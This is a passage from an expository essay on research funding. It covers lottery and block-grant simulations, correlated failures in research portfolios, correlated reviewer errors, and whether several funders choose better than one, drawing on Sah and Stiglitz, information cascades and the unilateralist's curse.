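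| Range of sight | Squares one project reveals | Share of the map visible at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 21 | 10% |
| 3 steps | 37 | 17% |
| 4 steps | 69 | 29% |
| 5 steps | 97 | 38% |

So merit selection does roughly as well as the lottery only when the panel can judge about a third of all possible projects from the start. Even this estimate favors the panel, because the agency in Avin's model makes no mistakes about the projects it can see.

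The comparison is also unfair to merit selection because Avin's visible-selection agency never pays to look beyond its range, which makes it as short-sighted as Zollman's researchers. An agency can explore deliberately without drawing lots, as in the earlier example of a funder who pays one doctor to keep testing a doubtful pill. Among Avin's realistic rules, only half-and-half sets money aside for exploration, and it spends that money at random. The results therefore support some exploration over none, but they don't show that a lottery is the best way to explore.

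### What the lottery's success depends on

Avin averaged only five runs per setting. That may be enough to detect a large gap between two rules, but not to tell which of the lottery, half-and-half or ideal selection performs best when their results are close.

Avin explains the lottery's success on large maps by saying that mavericks matter more when the landscape is larger relative to the community. His experiments don't test this, because he increased the number of researchers in proportion to the size of the map. A map with four times as many squares had four times as many researchers, so the same gap per researcher would make the total gap four times as large. The small maps also had very few researchers (about twelve at 50 by 50), so chance could easily hide a real difference there. Learning what a small field should do on a large landscape would require enlarging the map while keeping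 the number of researchers fixed. Fifty researchers on a 200-by-200 map would reveal less than 3% of it, so visible selection would probably do even worse, but Avin reports no such run.

All the researchers in Avin's simulations are equally able, so a good track record isn't evidence of ability. This removes one of the best reasons for renewing a grant. Avin accepts that his results don't extend to funders such as the Wellcome Trust that choose people instead of projects.

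The most doubtful assumption is that newcomers land on random squares. Most real newcomers train in existing laboratories and start with work similar to their supervisors', so a lottery among them would find much less that is new.

### Small grants for everyone

Sakamoto changes this assumption and adds a rule that Avin left out, the block grant, which gives everyone some money without a competition. In his model, 20 scientists work on a grid of 101 by 101 squares. The agency has 50 units of money per step, and the average project costs one unit. To represent peer review, the agency divides a share of the money equally among the five scientists who discovered the most in the previous step. The rest goes either to five lottery winners or equally to all 20 scientists.

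A scientist who does no research for two steps in a row leaves, and a newcomer takes her place. With probability q, which measures how open the field is to outsiders, the newcomer comes from another discipline and starts on a random square. Otherwise she comes from a laboratory in the field and starts on the same square as one of its current scientists. Avin's model resembles the case where q is 1.

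In a completely open field, averaged over 1,000 runs, lotteries and equal grants did about equally well, and the best policy awarded 60% to 80% of the money by competition. In a completely closed field, an agency choosing between a lottery and competition did best to award everything by competition. Equal grants beat the lottery whatever share of the money went to competition, except over a very short period. With equal grants, the best share for competition was 60% to 80% in the short run, but only 20% to 40% in the long run. After 50 steps, equal grants were clearly better for values of q below 0.2, and the lottery was slightly better above that.

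Sakamoto's equations show why. Suppose the agency awards half of its money by competition and has 25 units left. Five lottery winners get five units each, while equal grants give each of the twenty scientists 1.25 units. A scientist who isn't among the top five receives the same amount on average either way. But the number of projects she completes in a step is random, following a Poisson distribution, so a scientist with R units does no research at all with probability e^(−R). If α is her overall chance of a blank step, then

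- with equal grants, α = e^(−1.25) ≈ 0.29
- with the lottery, α = 0.75 + 0.25e^(−5) ≈ 0.75

A scientist leaves after two blank steps in a row, which takes (1 + α)/α² steps on average, or about 16 with equal grants and 3 with the lottery. At 1.25 projects per step, she completes about 20 projects before leaving with equal grants and about 4 with the lottery. A scientist who starts in a valley may need many moves to reach a hill, and under the lottery she usually leaves before she gets there. In a closed field, her replacement starts beside someone who is still funded, so the valley empties.

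Equal grants only work if small sums buy research. Sakamoto assumes that a grant buys research in exact proportion to its size, but acknowledges that a very small one might pay for nothing. If a method needs a critical mass, as in Kitcher's S-shaped return function, giving everyone 1.25 units could achieve less than giving a few people five. The results also depend heavily on the rule that removes people after two steps without a grant. In a field where universities pay salaries for life, losing a lottery twice wouldn't end anybody's research. When Sakamoto tried combining a lottery with equal grants, the best policy generally used only one of them.

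The result bears on how many allocators a field should have, although Sakamoto doesn't present it that way. Equal grants let each researcher allocate a small budget, so a closed field gains when twenty researchers separately decide how to spend part of its money. The gain comes from keeping them in different places, since all twenty follow the same hill-climbing rule.

### Can anyone judge an unfamiliar project?

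The case for lotteries assumes that there are many projects nobody can evaluate. The philosopher Baptiste Bedessem doubts this in *Should we fund research randomly?* (2019). He argues that nearly every project shares techniques, instruments or aims with work elsewhere, so somebody is usually able to see its value. For example, in 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum were studying how genes relate to enzymes in a mold. They chose to deprive the mold of certain vitamins partly because food and agricultural companies needed a way to measure those vitamins, so somebody in the food industry could have seen a use for their experiment in basic genetics.

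In terms of Avin's model, Bedessem argues that a panel may see only two steps, but all the people who could use a project's methods or results together see much further. If so, Avin's results suggest that the lottery would lose its advantage. The disagreement depends on how many projects are truly isolated, and neither Avin nor Bedessem has an estimate.

Bedessem proposes a vote in which all researchers, and perhaps citizens or their representatives, list the projects they want to fund within the agency's total budget. The agency would then support the projects listed most often. He prefers this to a proposal by Johan Bollen and colleagues (2014), in which each researcher passes money directly to other researchers, because he thinks their system would reward popular people rather than good projects.

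Voting and Bollen's scheme treat minorities very differently. Suppose a tenth of researchers support a neglected approach, and a project needs to appear on a fifth of the lists to win. The approach gets nothing under voting but could get a tenth of the money under Bollen's scheme. Voting consults thousands of judges but combines their opinions into one ranking, so the field still has a single allocator. Bedessem accepts that some rare subjects might disappear as a result. Losing them would be a serious drawback if the aim is exploration.

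In *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, Jamie Shaw (2018) draws on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend to argue that the models of Kitcher, Strevens, and Weisberg and Muldoon all assume that we can predict the content of future research. He exempts Zollman's model, whose researchers learn by trying. He also outlines a scheme that awards funding by lottery.

The objection is strong against a planner who calculates the best division from known chances of success. It is weaker against Avin's simulation, in which the modeler fixes the heights but the agency can't see most of them, and new hills appear without warning. If Shaw is right that even nearby projects are unpredictable, visible selection loses its only advantage, and the lottery looks better than it does in Avin's results. Avin warns against basing policy on one idealized model, and in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research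 Funds* (2018) he suggests that such models mainly help by clarifying the tradeoff. At least three funders already award some grants partly by lot.

### Researchers who run out of money

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the simple rules with language models that play the researchers, reviewers and funding panels. Researchers pay for their projects out of a budget and leave the field when it runs out. Those at universities apply to funding programs, some of which favor basic work and others practical missions, and each panel funds its top-ranked applicants. The simulated researchers select existing papers rather than produce new ones, so the simulation can't show which policy leads to more discoveries, but it can show who stays in the field.

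Jin and colleagues compare explorers, who move into distant topics, with cautious explorers, who move into nearby ones, and researchers who stay with familiar topics. Explorers had 29.8% of their papers accepted, compared with 37.2% for cautious explorers and 39.2% for those who stayed with familiar topics. After ten years, 41% of explorers were still active, compared with about 53% of the other two groups. As a result, communities made up mostly of explorers covered topics less evenly over the decade than communities of mostly cautious explorers. This fits Sakamoto's finding that a field has to retain explorers as well as admit them.

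With one paper per project, 22% of researchers never won a grant when the number of grants grew with demand, compared with 37% when the number was fixed. Jin and colleagues also designed a setting that makes panels penalize applicants who stray from their earlier work. This could test how a conservative funder affects a field, but they left the penalty at zero in every experiment they report.

### One agency or two on the same ground

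Avin and Sakamoto each compare rules for a single agency, and Jin and colleagues include several funding programs but don't vary their number, so none of the three simulations shows whether more funders would explore better. An invented landscape of sixteen projects in a row shows what the answer might depend on.

| Project | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
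| Value | 40 | 55 | done | 60 | 50 | 45 | 35 | 20 | 10 | done | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 80 |

Researchers have finished projects 3 and 10. The field can pay for two more projects each year, and someone is always willing to carry out any project. As in Avin's visible selection, an agency can judge only projects within two steps of finished ones, and it picks the most valuable of these. At the start, it cannot judge the best projects, 14 to 16.

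A single agency spends three years on projects 1 to 7, because they all look better than anything near project 10. It doesn't fund project 12, which reveals projects 13 and 14, until the fourth year. With two agencies that have one grant each, one might know only the work around project 3 and the other only the work around project 10. The second agency's best option in its first year is project 12, so it reaches the valuable projects three years sooner.

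| Total value after | One agency | Two agencies, separate evidence | Two agencies, shared evidence, no coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 115 | 90 | 60 |
| 2 years | 210 | 235 | 115 |
| 3 years | 285 | 385 | 165 |
| 4 years | 335 | 510 | 210 |
| 6 years | 665 | 665 | 285 |

The last column shows two agencies that read all of each other's results but don't announce their plans. Both fund the best visible project every year, and the duplicate grant adds nothing. If they agree not to duplicate each other's grants, they choose the same projects as the single agency and do equally well.

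The separate agencies do better here because there is a hill to find. If projects 13 to 16 were worth only 10 each, the separate agencies would total 235 after three years, against 285 for the single agency. They therefore finish 100 ahead of the single agency if the hill exists and 50 behind if it doesn't, so over three years they do better on average if the chance of a hidden hill is more than one in three.

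A single agency could match the two agencies by reserving one grant a year for the projects around number 10. In the first year it would have to fund a project worth 30 instead of one worth 55, and somebody would have to defend that choice. The separate agency makes the same choice without planning to, because it knows of nothing better. But this depends on the two agencies knowing different areas. If both had started with the work around project 3, both would have funded project 4 in the first year.

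## How much does correlated error cost a portfolio of research bets?

A second project adds little if it fails whenever the first one does, just as a second agency adds little if it knows the same part of the field as the first.

An investor who doesn't mind risk can ignore correlation between shares, because a share portfolio is worth the sum of its parts, and the expected sum is the same whether or not the parts rise and fall together. In research, however, often only one project in a portfolio ends up being valuable, as Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. A manufacturer, for example, only wants the best available technique. Strevens's winner-contributes-all races have the same feature. If one success is enough, correlation matters even to a funder who is indifferent to risk, because it changes the chance that at least one project works.

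### Ten approaches to one problem

Suppose a field can try ten approaches to a problem, each with a 10% chance of working. If the outcomes are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so at least one works with probability about 0.65.

Now suppose all ten approaches depend on the same assumption, such as that a particular protein causes a disease. The assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and if it is, each approach independently has a 50% chance of working. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but all ten fail if the assumption is false, so the chance that at least one works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^10), or about 20%.

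The average number of successes is one in both cases, but with the shared assumption there are usually none and occasionally about five. A company that could sell all five drugs might not mind, but a field that needs one answer gains nothing from the other four.

The field is more likely to succeed if it divides the ten approaches among several independent assumptions, each 20% likely to be true. A group of m approaches sharing one assumption succeeds with probability g = 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^m), and at least one of k such groups succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − g)^k.

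| Arrangement of the ten approaches | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| All ten on one assumption | 20% |
| Two groups of five | 35% |
| Five groups of two | 56% |
| Ten different assumptions | 65% |

Extra projects that rely on the same assumption soon add little to the chance that at least one succeeds. That chance is 10% with one project, 15% with two, 17.5% with three and 18.75% with four. The remaining six together add just over one percentage point.

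The other assumptions don't have to be as plausible as the first. If the only alternative is 10% likely to be true instead of 20%, the best split is six projects on the first assumption and four on the second, which gives a 27% chance of success. If all ten projects are on the first assumption, moving one to the second adds about four percentage points.

Correlation can also help. Dasgupta and Maskin note that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, and nobody knows in advance which. If exactly one of the ten approaches will work, funding all ten guarantees success. Kitcher's assumption that his two methods can't both succeed is a milder case.

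### One funder with ten bets, or ten funders with one each

The number of funders doesn't affect any of these calculations. If ten funders each back one approach and all ten approaches rest on the same assumption, the chance of at least one success is 20%. A single funder backing all ten has the same chance, and one backing only four has nearly the same. But a single funder who notices the shared assumption can raise the chance to 56% by spreading the money over five assumptions.

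The United States did something like this during the Second World War. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recounts that the defense authorities initially supported five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and took four of them into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favorites in December 1941, but they proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled the planned plant in November 1942. Funding methods that could fail for different reasons protected a single allocator from its own bad guess, though few research funders have a wartime budget.

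Several funders can also spread their bets without a plan if they choose independently. If ten funders each pick one of the five assumptions at random, the chance of at least one success is 51%, not far below the planner's 56%. If one assumption is fashionable and each funder has an 80% chance of picking it, the chance of at least one success falls to 33%.

Planning can also fail, because the planner may not know which assumptions are linked. Suppose each of the five assumptions is still 20% likely to be true, but all five are false unless a deeper premise, itself 40% likely, is true. Funding two projects on each assumption then gives a 36% chance of at least one success instead of 56%, although the list of projects looks just as varied.

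Recent studies of venture capital, where investors also depend on a few big successes, report similar difficulties. *Beyond Picking Winners* (2026) finds that spreading investments over several markets reduces but doesn't remove the effect of correlation on extreme outcomes. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026), a portfolio with less sector variety had slightly less downside risk than a more varied one, because healthcare is only weakly correlated with the other sectors.

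So counting topics isn't enough. *Project portfolio planning in the pharmaceutical industry* (2025) lets a company require a minimum number of projects in each disease area, partly to reduce scientific risk. These minimums reduce that risk only if different disease areas rely on different assumptions. Two drugs for different diseases may fail together if they act on the same biological pathway, and two drugs for the same disease may have little in common.

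### When parallel projects pay

The economist Richard Nelson studied parallel projects while at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he argued that they make most sense when the technical advance is large, the best design is unclear, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

Scherer describes an example from Nelson's 1961 article in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at once and then develops a good design if it has one. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the results are as follows, in millions of dollars.

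| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

The second prototype pays for itself even if delay costs nothing. It raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million in expected development costs. Three prototypes are best once the cost of delay is included.

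These figures assume that the designs succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that they all use the same new engine, which has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each design has an 80% chance of being good, and if not, they are all poor. One design still has a 40% chance of being good, but adding a second raises the chance of getting at least one good design only to 48%. The second prototype would cost $10 million and save only $4 million and 2.4 months, so the Air Force should build just one.

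Scherer's main criticism is that Nelson considered only two approaches, building one prototype or building several at the same time. The Air Force could instead build a prototype, see whether it is good, and build another only if it isn't. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million and takes 65.7 months on average. It is cheaper than any of Nelson's options but slower, so it is the better choice only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. In Scherer's calculations, with a 1% chance of success per trial, running the trials in two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, and further rounds added little profit.

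Working in rounds is particularly useful when projects share an assumption, because each failure is evidence against that assumption. In the ten-approach example, one failure lowers the probability that the shared assumption is true from 20% to 11%, and three failures lower it to 3%. A funder who tries two or three approaches first can move the rest of the money to approaches based on a different assumption. If the approaches were independent, early failures would give the funder no reason to move the money.

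Scherer also considers problems where more than one success is valuable. He simulates a dartboard with 100 possible payoffs, a few of them enormous. Each throw represents a research project and hits one payoff at random, and hitting the same payoff twice adds nothing. In 100 throws, about 36 land on payoffs already hit. He warns that an organization favoring certain broad technical approaches would duplicate more results and earn less from the same number of projects, though he doesn't simulate this.

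### Why competing teams choose similar projects

Research teams may not spread themselves over different assumptions without a funder's help. In a model by Dasgupta and Maskin, two teams each choose a project from a line. Projects that are closer together have more correlated results, and projects far from the middle cost more because they are unusual. Society benefits only from the better result, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that under these conditions the teams choose projects that are too similar.

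Suppose two teams compete for a prize using the same popular method, which has a 50% chance of working for both and otherwise fails for both. If both succeed, they split the prize, so each expects 25% of it. If one team switched to an independent method with a 30% chance of success, the chance that somebody solves the problem would rise from 50% to 65%. But the switching team's expected share would fall to 22.5%, while its rival's would rise to 42.5%, so the team keeps the popular method. In this example, a team won't switch to an independent method with less than a one-in-three chance of success, although society would gain from a switch to any such method that might work.

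Dasgupta and Maskin began from Merton's observation that several teams often make the same discovery independently. They point out that even an ideal portfolio sometimes produces duplicates, so duplicates alone don't show that research is too similar. In the ten-approach example, if at least one approach works, the chance that another also works is 41% when the approaches are independent and 99% when they all share one assumption. The useful test is whether duplicates occur more often than they would in a well-spread portfolio, but this is hard to measure because failed attempts rarely leave a record.

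They call their conclusion that there are too many duplicates "tentative". The proof covers two identical teams, and they present no data. Yet they end by saying that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". They also show that competing teams with independent projects will often take too much risk, because a risky project gives them a chance of beating a rival who does well. Competition may therefore produce risky projects that all depend on the same idea. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* reaches a related result about quantity. Some duplication among firms is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but competing firms may duplicate too much.

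*Designing Scientific Grants*, a more recent survey by Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), discusses how a funder could reduce crowding. Too many firms enter "hot" areas because they can patent an invention but not an open problem, and the survey suggests that academics may do the same. A funder could draw researchers away with large grants in other areas. In subjects that need expensive equipment, it could also limit entry by limiting how many teams it funds.

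But moving researchers to new topics costs money. Carnehl and colleagues report Kyle Myers's 2020 study of the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes invites applications on a chosen topic. Researchers were much more likely to apply if the topic resembled their earlier work, and the agency had to offer more money to attract as many applications as it would get by letting researchers choose the topic. Carnehl and colleagues also describe a model by Carnehl and Johannes Schneider in which researchers stay too close to existing knowledge, partly because questions near known answers are easier to study. Ordinary grants make research somewhat more novel in that model, but they can't get anyone to attempt a very distant question, which may require a prize or a grant tied to that question.

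### When to concentrate anyway

Spreading bets is a mistake if the alternative assumptions are unlikely enough. Suppose a funder already has three projects on the assumption that is 20% likely. A fourth would add 1.25 percentage points to the chance of success, and a first project on a different assumption would add more if that assumption were at least 3% likely. If the funder has only one project, a second on the same assumption would add five points, and a project on a different assumption would add more only if that assumption were at least 11% likely. A funder with money for two projects therefore has more reason to concentrate than one with money for ten.

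High fixed costs also favor concentration. Suppose the total budget equals the cost of ten projects, and entering a new line of research, with its own equipment and training, costs as much as two. Backing one assumption leaves money for eight projects and gives a 20% chance of success. Backing two leaves money for three projects on each and gives 32%. If entry costs as much as four projects, backing one assumption leaves money for six projects and gives 19.7%, slightly better than the 19% from backing two with one project each. The same problem also arises with a method that needs a critical mass. Dasgupta and Maskin say that a field should pursue a single project if the advantages of scale outweigh those of diversification.

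Sometimes nobody can find an approach that avoids the shared assumption. *Towards a Framework for a New Research Ecosystem* (2023) discusses funding medical research with bonds backed by a large pool of projects. This looks difficult for Alzheimer's disease, because projects are extremely likely to fail and there are too few ways to diversify. A funder in this position should usually run a smaller portfolio, since four projects on one assumption are nearly as good as ten. The money saved could fund a direct test of the assumption or work on a different problem.

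### Judges who make the same mistake

The people who choose projects can also make correlated errors. Suppose n judges score a proposal, their errors are equally large on average, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. If one judge's error has variance σ², the average of all n scores has an error with variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Independent judges would need to number

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

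to do equally well. Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent judges. If each judge is typically off by 10 points out of 100, the average of ten independent judges is off by about 3 points, and the average of these ten is off by more than 7.

| Correlation between judges' errors | Ten judges are worth | A hundred judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
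| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Averaging judges' scores cancels only the errors that differ from judge to judge. If the judges are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, the average of any number of them is never more accurate than the average of 1/ρ independent judges. Two independent judges are therefore more accurate than any number whose errors correlate at 0.5.

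A similar problem arises when judges vote yes or no. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the jury theorem in the eighteenth century. If an odd number of judges vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right than any one judge, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows. If eleven such judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time.

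Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that large juries remain reliable if the average correlation between votes is small enough. Peleg and Zamir's *Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2008) extends the theorem to judges whose votes correlate and whose abilities differ. But stronger correlation can make larger panels less accurate. For example, if each judge is right 90% of the time on the four proposals in ten that are straightforward, and 40% of the time on the six that are misleading, a single judge is right 60% of the time. A majority of eleven is right 55% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 41% of the time, because the larger panel almost always gets the misleading proposals wrong.

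The votes in this example have a correlation of 0.25. Another panel of eleven could have the same correlation because all its judges repeat one adviser's opinion a quarter of the time and otherwise vote independently. If the adviser and the judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 72% of the time. A funder therefore can't judge from the correlation alone whether a larger panel is worth having. Kaniovski (2008) proves one theorem in which positive correlation makes a jury less accurate, and adding members can lower its accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size. In another of his theorems, which covers a particular family of probability distributions, correlation has no effect on accuracy.

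A funder that knows which judges think alike can count their votes differently. Suppose seven judges are each right 70% of the time. Five trained in the same laboratory and always vote together, while the other two are independent. A simple majority always follows the five, so it is right 70% of the time. If the five share a single vote, a majority of the resulting three votes is right 78% of the time. Guillermo Owen showed in 1986 that this kind of two-stage voting can be more reliable than a direct majority when judges fall into groups with correlated views.

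## When do several funders judge better than one?

A panel combines its judges' scores or votes into a single decision, but when funders are separate, an applicant turned down by one can try the next. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modeled this difference in the 1980s to compare market economies with bureaucratic ones, and their model fits grants just as well.

### Either judge or both

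Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways of arranging fallible judges (the final version of the paper appeared in 1986). In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every judge approves it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if any one of them does. If each judge approves a certain kind of project with probability p, and the judges err independently, then two judges approve it with probability

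- p² in a hierarchy
- p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p) in a polyarchy

Suppose a judge approves 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. Two such judges in a polyarchy approve 84% of the good projects and 36% of the bad, while in a hierarchy they approve 36% of the good and 4% of the bad. If one project in ten is good, the results for a hundred proposals are as follows.

| Arrangement | Good projects funded (of 10) | Bad projects funded (of 90) |
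|---|---|---|
| Two judges, both must approve | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| One judge | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Two judges, either can approve | 8.4 | 32.4 |

A second independent funder adds 2.4 good projects and 14.4 bad ones, or six bad projects for every good one. So the second funder adds value overall only if the gain from a good project is more than six times the loss from a bad one.

A second judge with a veto removes the same numbers, 2.4 good projects and 14.4 bad ones. A single judge's results are therefore always halfway between those of the two arrangements, so if reviews cost nothing, one of the arrangements is at least as good as the single judge. Sah and Stiglitz explain this in terms of mixed reviews. When two judges agree, both arrangements make the same decision. When they disagree, a polyarchy funds the project and a hierarchy rejects it, so the choice between the arrangements depends on whether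 projects with mixed reviews are worth funding on average.

Each further funder is harder to justify, because each one leaves a smaller share of good projects among the rejects. In this example, a third funder is worthwhile only if a good project is worth twelve times the loss on a bad one, and a fourth only if it is worth twenty-four times the loss. If a good project is worth a hundred times the loss, six funders are worthwhile.

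The second chance also helps good projects most when judges are evenly divided on them, because it raises a project's chance of approval by p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. A second funder adds 25 percentage points for such a project, but less than five for a breakthrough that 95% of judges would recognize.

None of this depends on the number of institutions. A single foundation is a polyarchy if either of two program officers can approve a grant alone, and two foundations form a hierarchy if they only fund projects jointly.

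### When judges adjust their standards

The figures above are for judges who apply the same standard whether or not someone else is also judging. Sah and Stiglitz show that judges should be stricter in a polyarchy than in a hierarchy, because nobody checks their approvals and others have already rejected some of the proposals they see. In the example, the second funder receives 76 rejected proposals, of which only four are good, about one in nineteen instead of one in ten.

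This can reverse the earlier result. Suppose raising the bar lowers a judge's approval rates for good and bad projects by the same number of percentage points, so that a strict judge approves 40% of the good projects and none of the bad. Two strict funders in a polyarchy then approve 64% of good projects and no bad ones. In this example, no hierarchy can do as well if the gain from a good project is less than nine times the loss from a bad one. Sah and Stiglitz state a more general result for cases where the gain and loss are equal, which is that the polyarchy does better if fewer than half of all projects are good. They think bad ideas usually outnumber good ones, which would favor polyarchy here.

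That conclusion assumes that judges' errors have a maximum size, so a strict enough judge can exclude every bad project. If errors follow a bell curve, a few bad projects will pass any standard. When a good project gains six times what a bad one loses, and each arrangement uses its best standard, the two arrangements perform almost equally well. The hierarchy is slightly ahead, and both do about 30% better than one judge. If judges can adjust their standards, getting a second independent opinion matters much more than whether each judge has a veto.

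### What a fixed budget changes

The basic model sets no limit on spending, so both systems fund every project they approve, and a polyarchy spends more than a hierarchy. In the example, a polyarchy funds about 41 projects in a hundred, while a hierarchy funds seven. If there were money for only seven, and the polyarchy drew its seven at random from the 41, it would fund 1.4 good projects on average and the hierarchy would fund 3.5.

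Real funders with a limited budget would raise or lower their standards so that the projects they approved used up the money. Sah and Stiglitz point out that this simplifies the comparison. Each arrangement funds the same number of projects, so the better one approves more good projects, no matter how much a good project is worth. Suppose there is money for ten of the hundred proposals, errors follow a bell curve, and each judge is as able as before.

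| Arrangement | Good projects among the ten funded |
|---|---|
| One judge | 3.6 |
| Two judges, either can approve | 4.1 |
| Two judges, both must approve | 4.4 |
| Two judges, average their scores | 4.9 |

A fixed budget removes the polyarchy's main advantage, which was funding more projects. Two judges who average their scores then do best, because a score carries more information than a yes or a no. An excellent score from one judge can outweigh a slightly disappointing one from the other, which neither kind of vote allows.

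So the case for several funders depends partly on where their money comes from. If a new foundation brings money the field wouldn't otherwise have, the six-to-one test applies. If it only takes over part of an existing budget, it has to judge better than a single funder who hires a second judge and averages the scores.

### Duplicated work and gaps

Having several funders also duplicates some work. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, treat the cost of evaluation as central, because an organization that could evaluate projects at no cost could make perfect decisions by adding judges. In the example, one judge needs 100 reviews to evaluate a hundred proposals. A hierarchy needs 124, because its second judge reads only the proposals the first approved, and a polyarchy needs 176, because its second judge reads all the proposals the first rejected. Applicants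 also have to write more proposals.

Funders who share evidence but not plans may also pay for the same project twice, as the two agencies on the sixteen-project landscape did. Or they may make the opposite mistake, with each leaving a project to the others. Suppose a project is worth four times its cost to each of several funders, one grant is enough, and each would rather somebody else paid. If they can't coordinate and they all reason alike, each funds the project with the probability that makes paying and waiting equally attractive. With two funders, that probability is 75%, so both pay 56% of the time and neither pays 6% of the time. With ten funders, each pays only 14% of the time. Two or more pay in 43% of cases, and nobody pays in 21%, more than three times as often as with two funders.

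Both problems disappear if one funder announces that it will pay. Gaps are harder to close when no funder regards a project as its responsibility, because nobody has a plan to announce.

### When funders follow one another

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and a paper by Abhijit Banerjee from the same year showed how people who decide in turn can come to ignore their own evidence. An information cascade begins when earlier choices are such strong evidence that the next person does best to copy them regardless of her own evidence. Later people then learn nothing from her choice, so they copy as well.

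Suppose funders consider a project one after another. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and each sees what earlier funders decided but not why. If the first two approve, the third should approve even if its own evidence is unfavorable, and so should everyone after that. In the simplest version of the model, a funder with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin, and the group settles on the right decision 75% of the time, barely better than the 70% one funder achieves alone. If eleven funders voted without seeing one another's decisions, the majority would be right 92% of the time.

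*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on cascades. In one example, which is similar to the case of a rejected grant application, patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did.

Cascades can also cancel the second chance that several funders are supposed to provide. Take the judges who approve 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and suppose a good project is worth four times the loss on a bad one. The first funder should fund a project it likes, since one in four of those is good. If it rejects a project, a second funder who likes that project and knows of the rejection should reject it too, because only one such project in seven is good. A third funder who likes it and sees both rejections should also reject it. If the third funder knew that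 the second had liked the project, two favorable reviews out of three would give it a one-in-three chance of being good, and funding it would be worthwhile. But because funders see only earlier decisions, a good project that the first funder rejects is never funded, however many funders there are.

Hiding the first rejection wouldn't solve this, because the second funder would unknowingly fund projects with only a one-in-seven chance of being good. Sharing the reviews themselves does help. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that people who see earlier evidence as well as earlier choices eventually settle on the right answer. They also stress that cascades are fragile, because the people in them are never very confident. A modest piece of new public evidence, such as the result of a small pilot study, may be enough to get funders judging for themselves again.

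### One mistaken yes

A bad project usually wastes only its funder's money, but some research could harm everybody, such as work that makes a virus spread more easily. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider what happens when any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead with something that affects everyone. The person most likely to act is the one who most overestimates the benefits. If each of N people wrongly judges a harmful project to be worthwhile with probability p, the chance that at least one of them does is

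1 − (1 − p)^N

If each funder makes that mistake 5% of the time, the project goes ahead 5% of the time with one funder, 23% with five, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. This can happen even if all the funders are careful and want only the common good.

For example, the landowner Thomas Austin released a few imported rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him, and it took only one person who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm" for the release to happen.

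Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Funders can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, although this takes time, may not produce agreement, and can be dangerous if the information itself is what makes the project harmful. A funder can also correct for the curse on its own, by assuming that every other funder has decided against the project and acting only if the project still seems likely to be good. In their model, projects vary in true value around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each judge's error is equally large. The best threshold for acting is then an estimated value of 0.54 with two judges and 1 with four.

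With four judges, the higher bar cuts the chance that a project whose true value is −1 goes ahead from about half to 9%, while a project whose true value is +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But a funder can choose the right bar only if it knows roughly how many others could fund the same work.

An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their principle. The objection is strong against a general habit of deferring to the majority, since much valuable research started with someone nearly everyone else thought was wrong. It is weaker where a mistake would be severe and irreversible, because the fact that most lone decisions turned out well is little evidence about the rare one that would not.

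The same arithmetic works against good projects when any one party can block them. If each of ten funders has a veto and wrongly objects to 5% of safe projects, 40% of safe projects never start.

### What a single funder can't see

A lone funder avoids most of these problems, but the applicants it rejects have nowhere else to apply. In the example, it turns away 40% of good projects, compared with 16% when there are two funders with the same standards.

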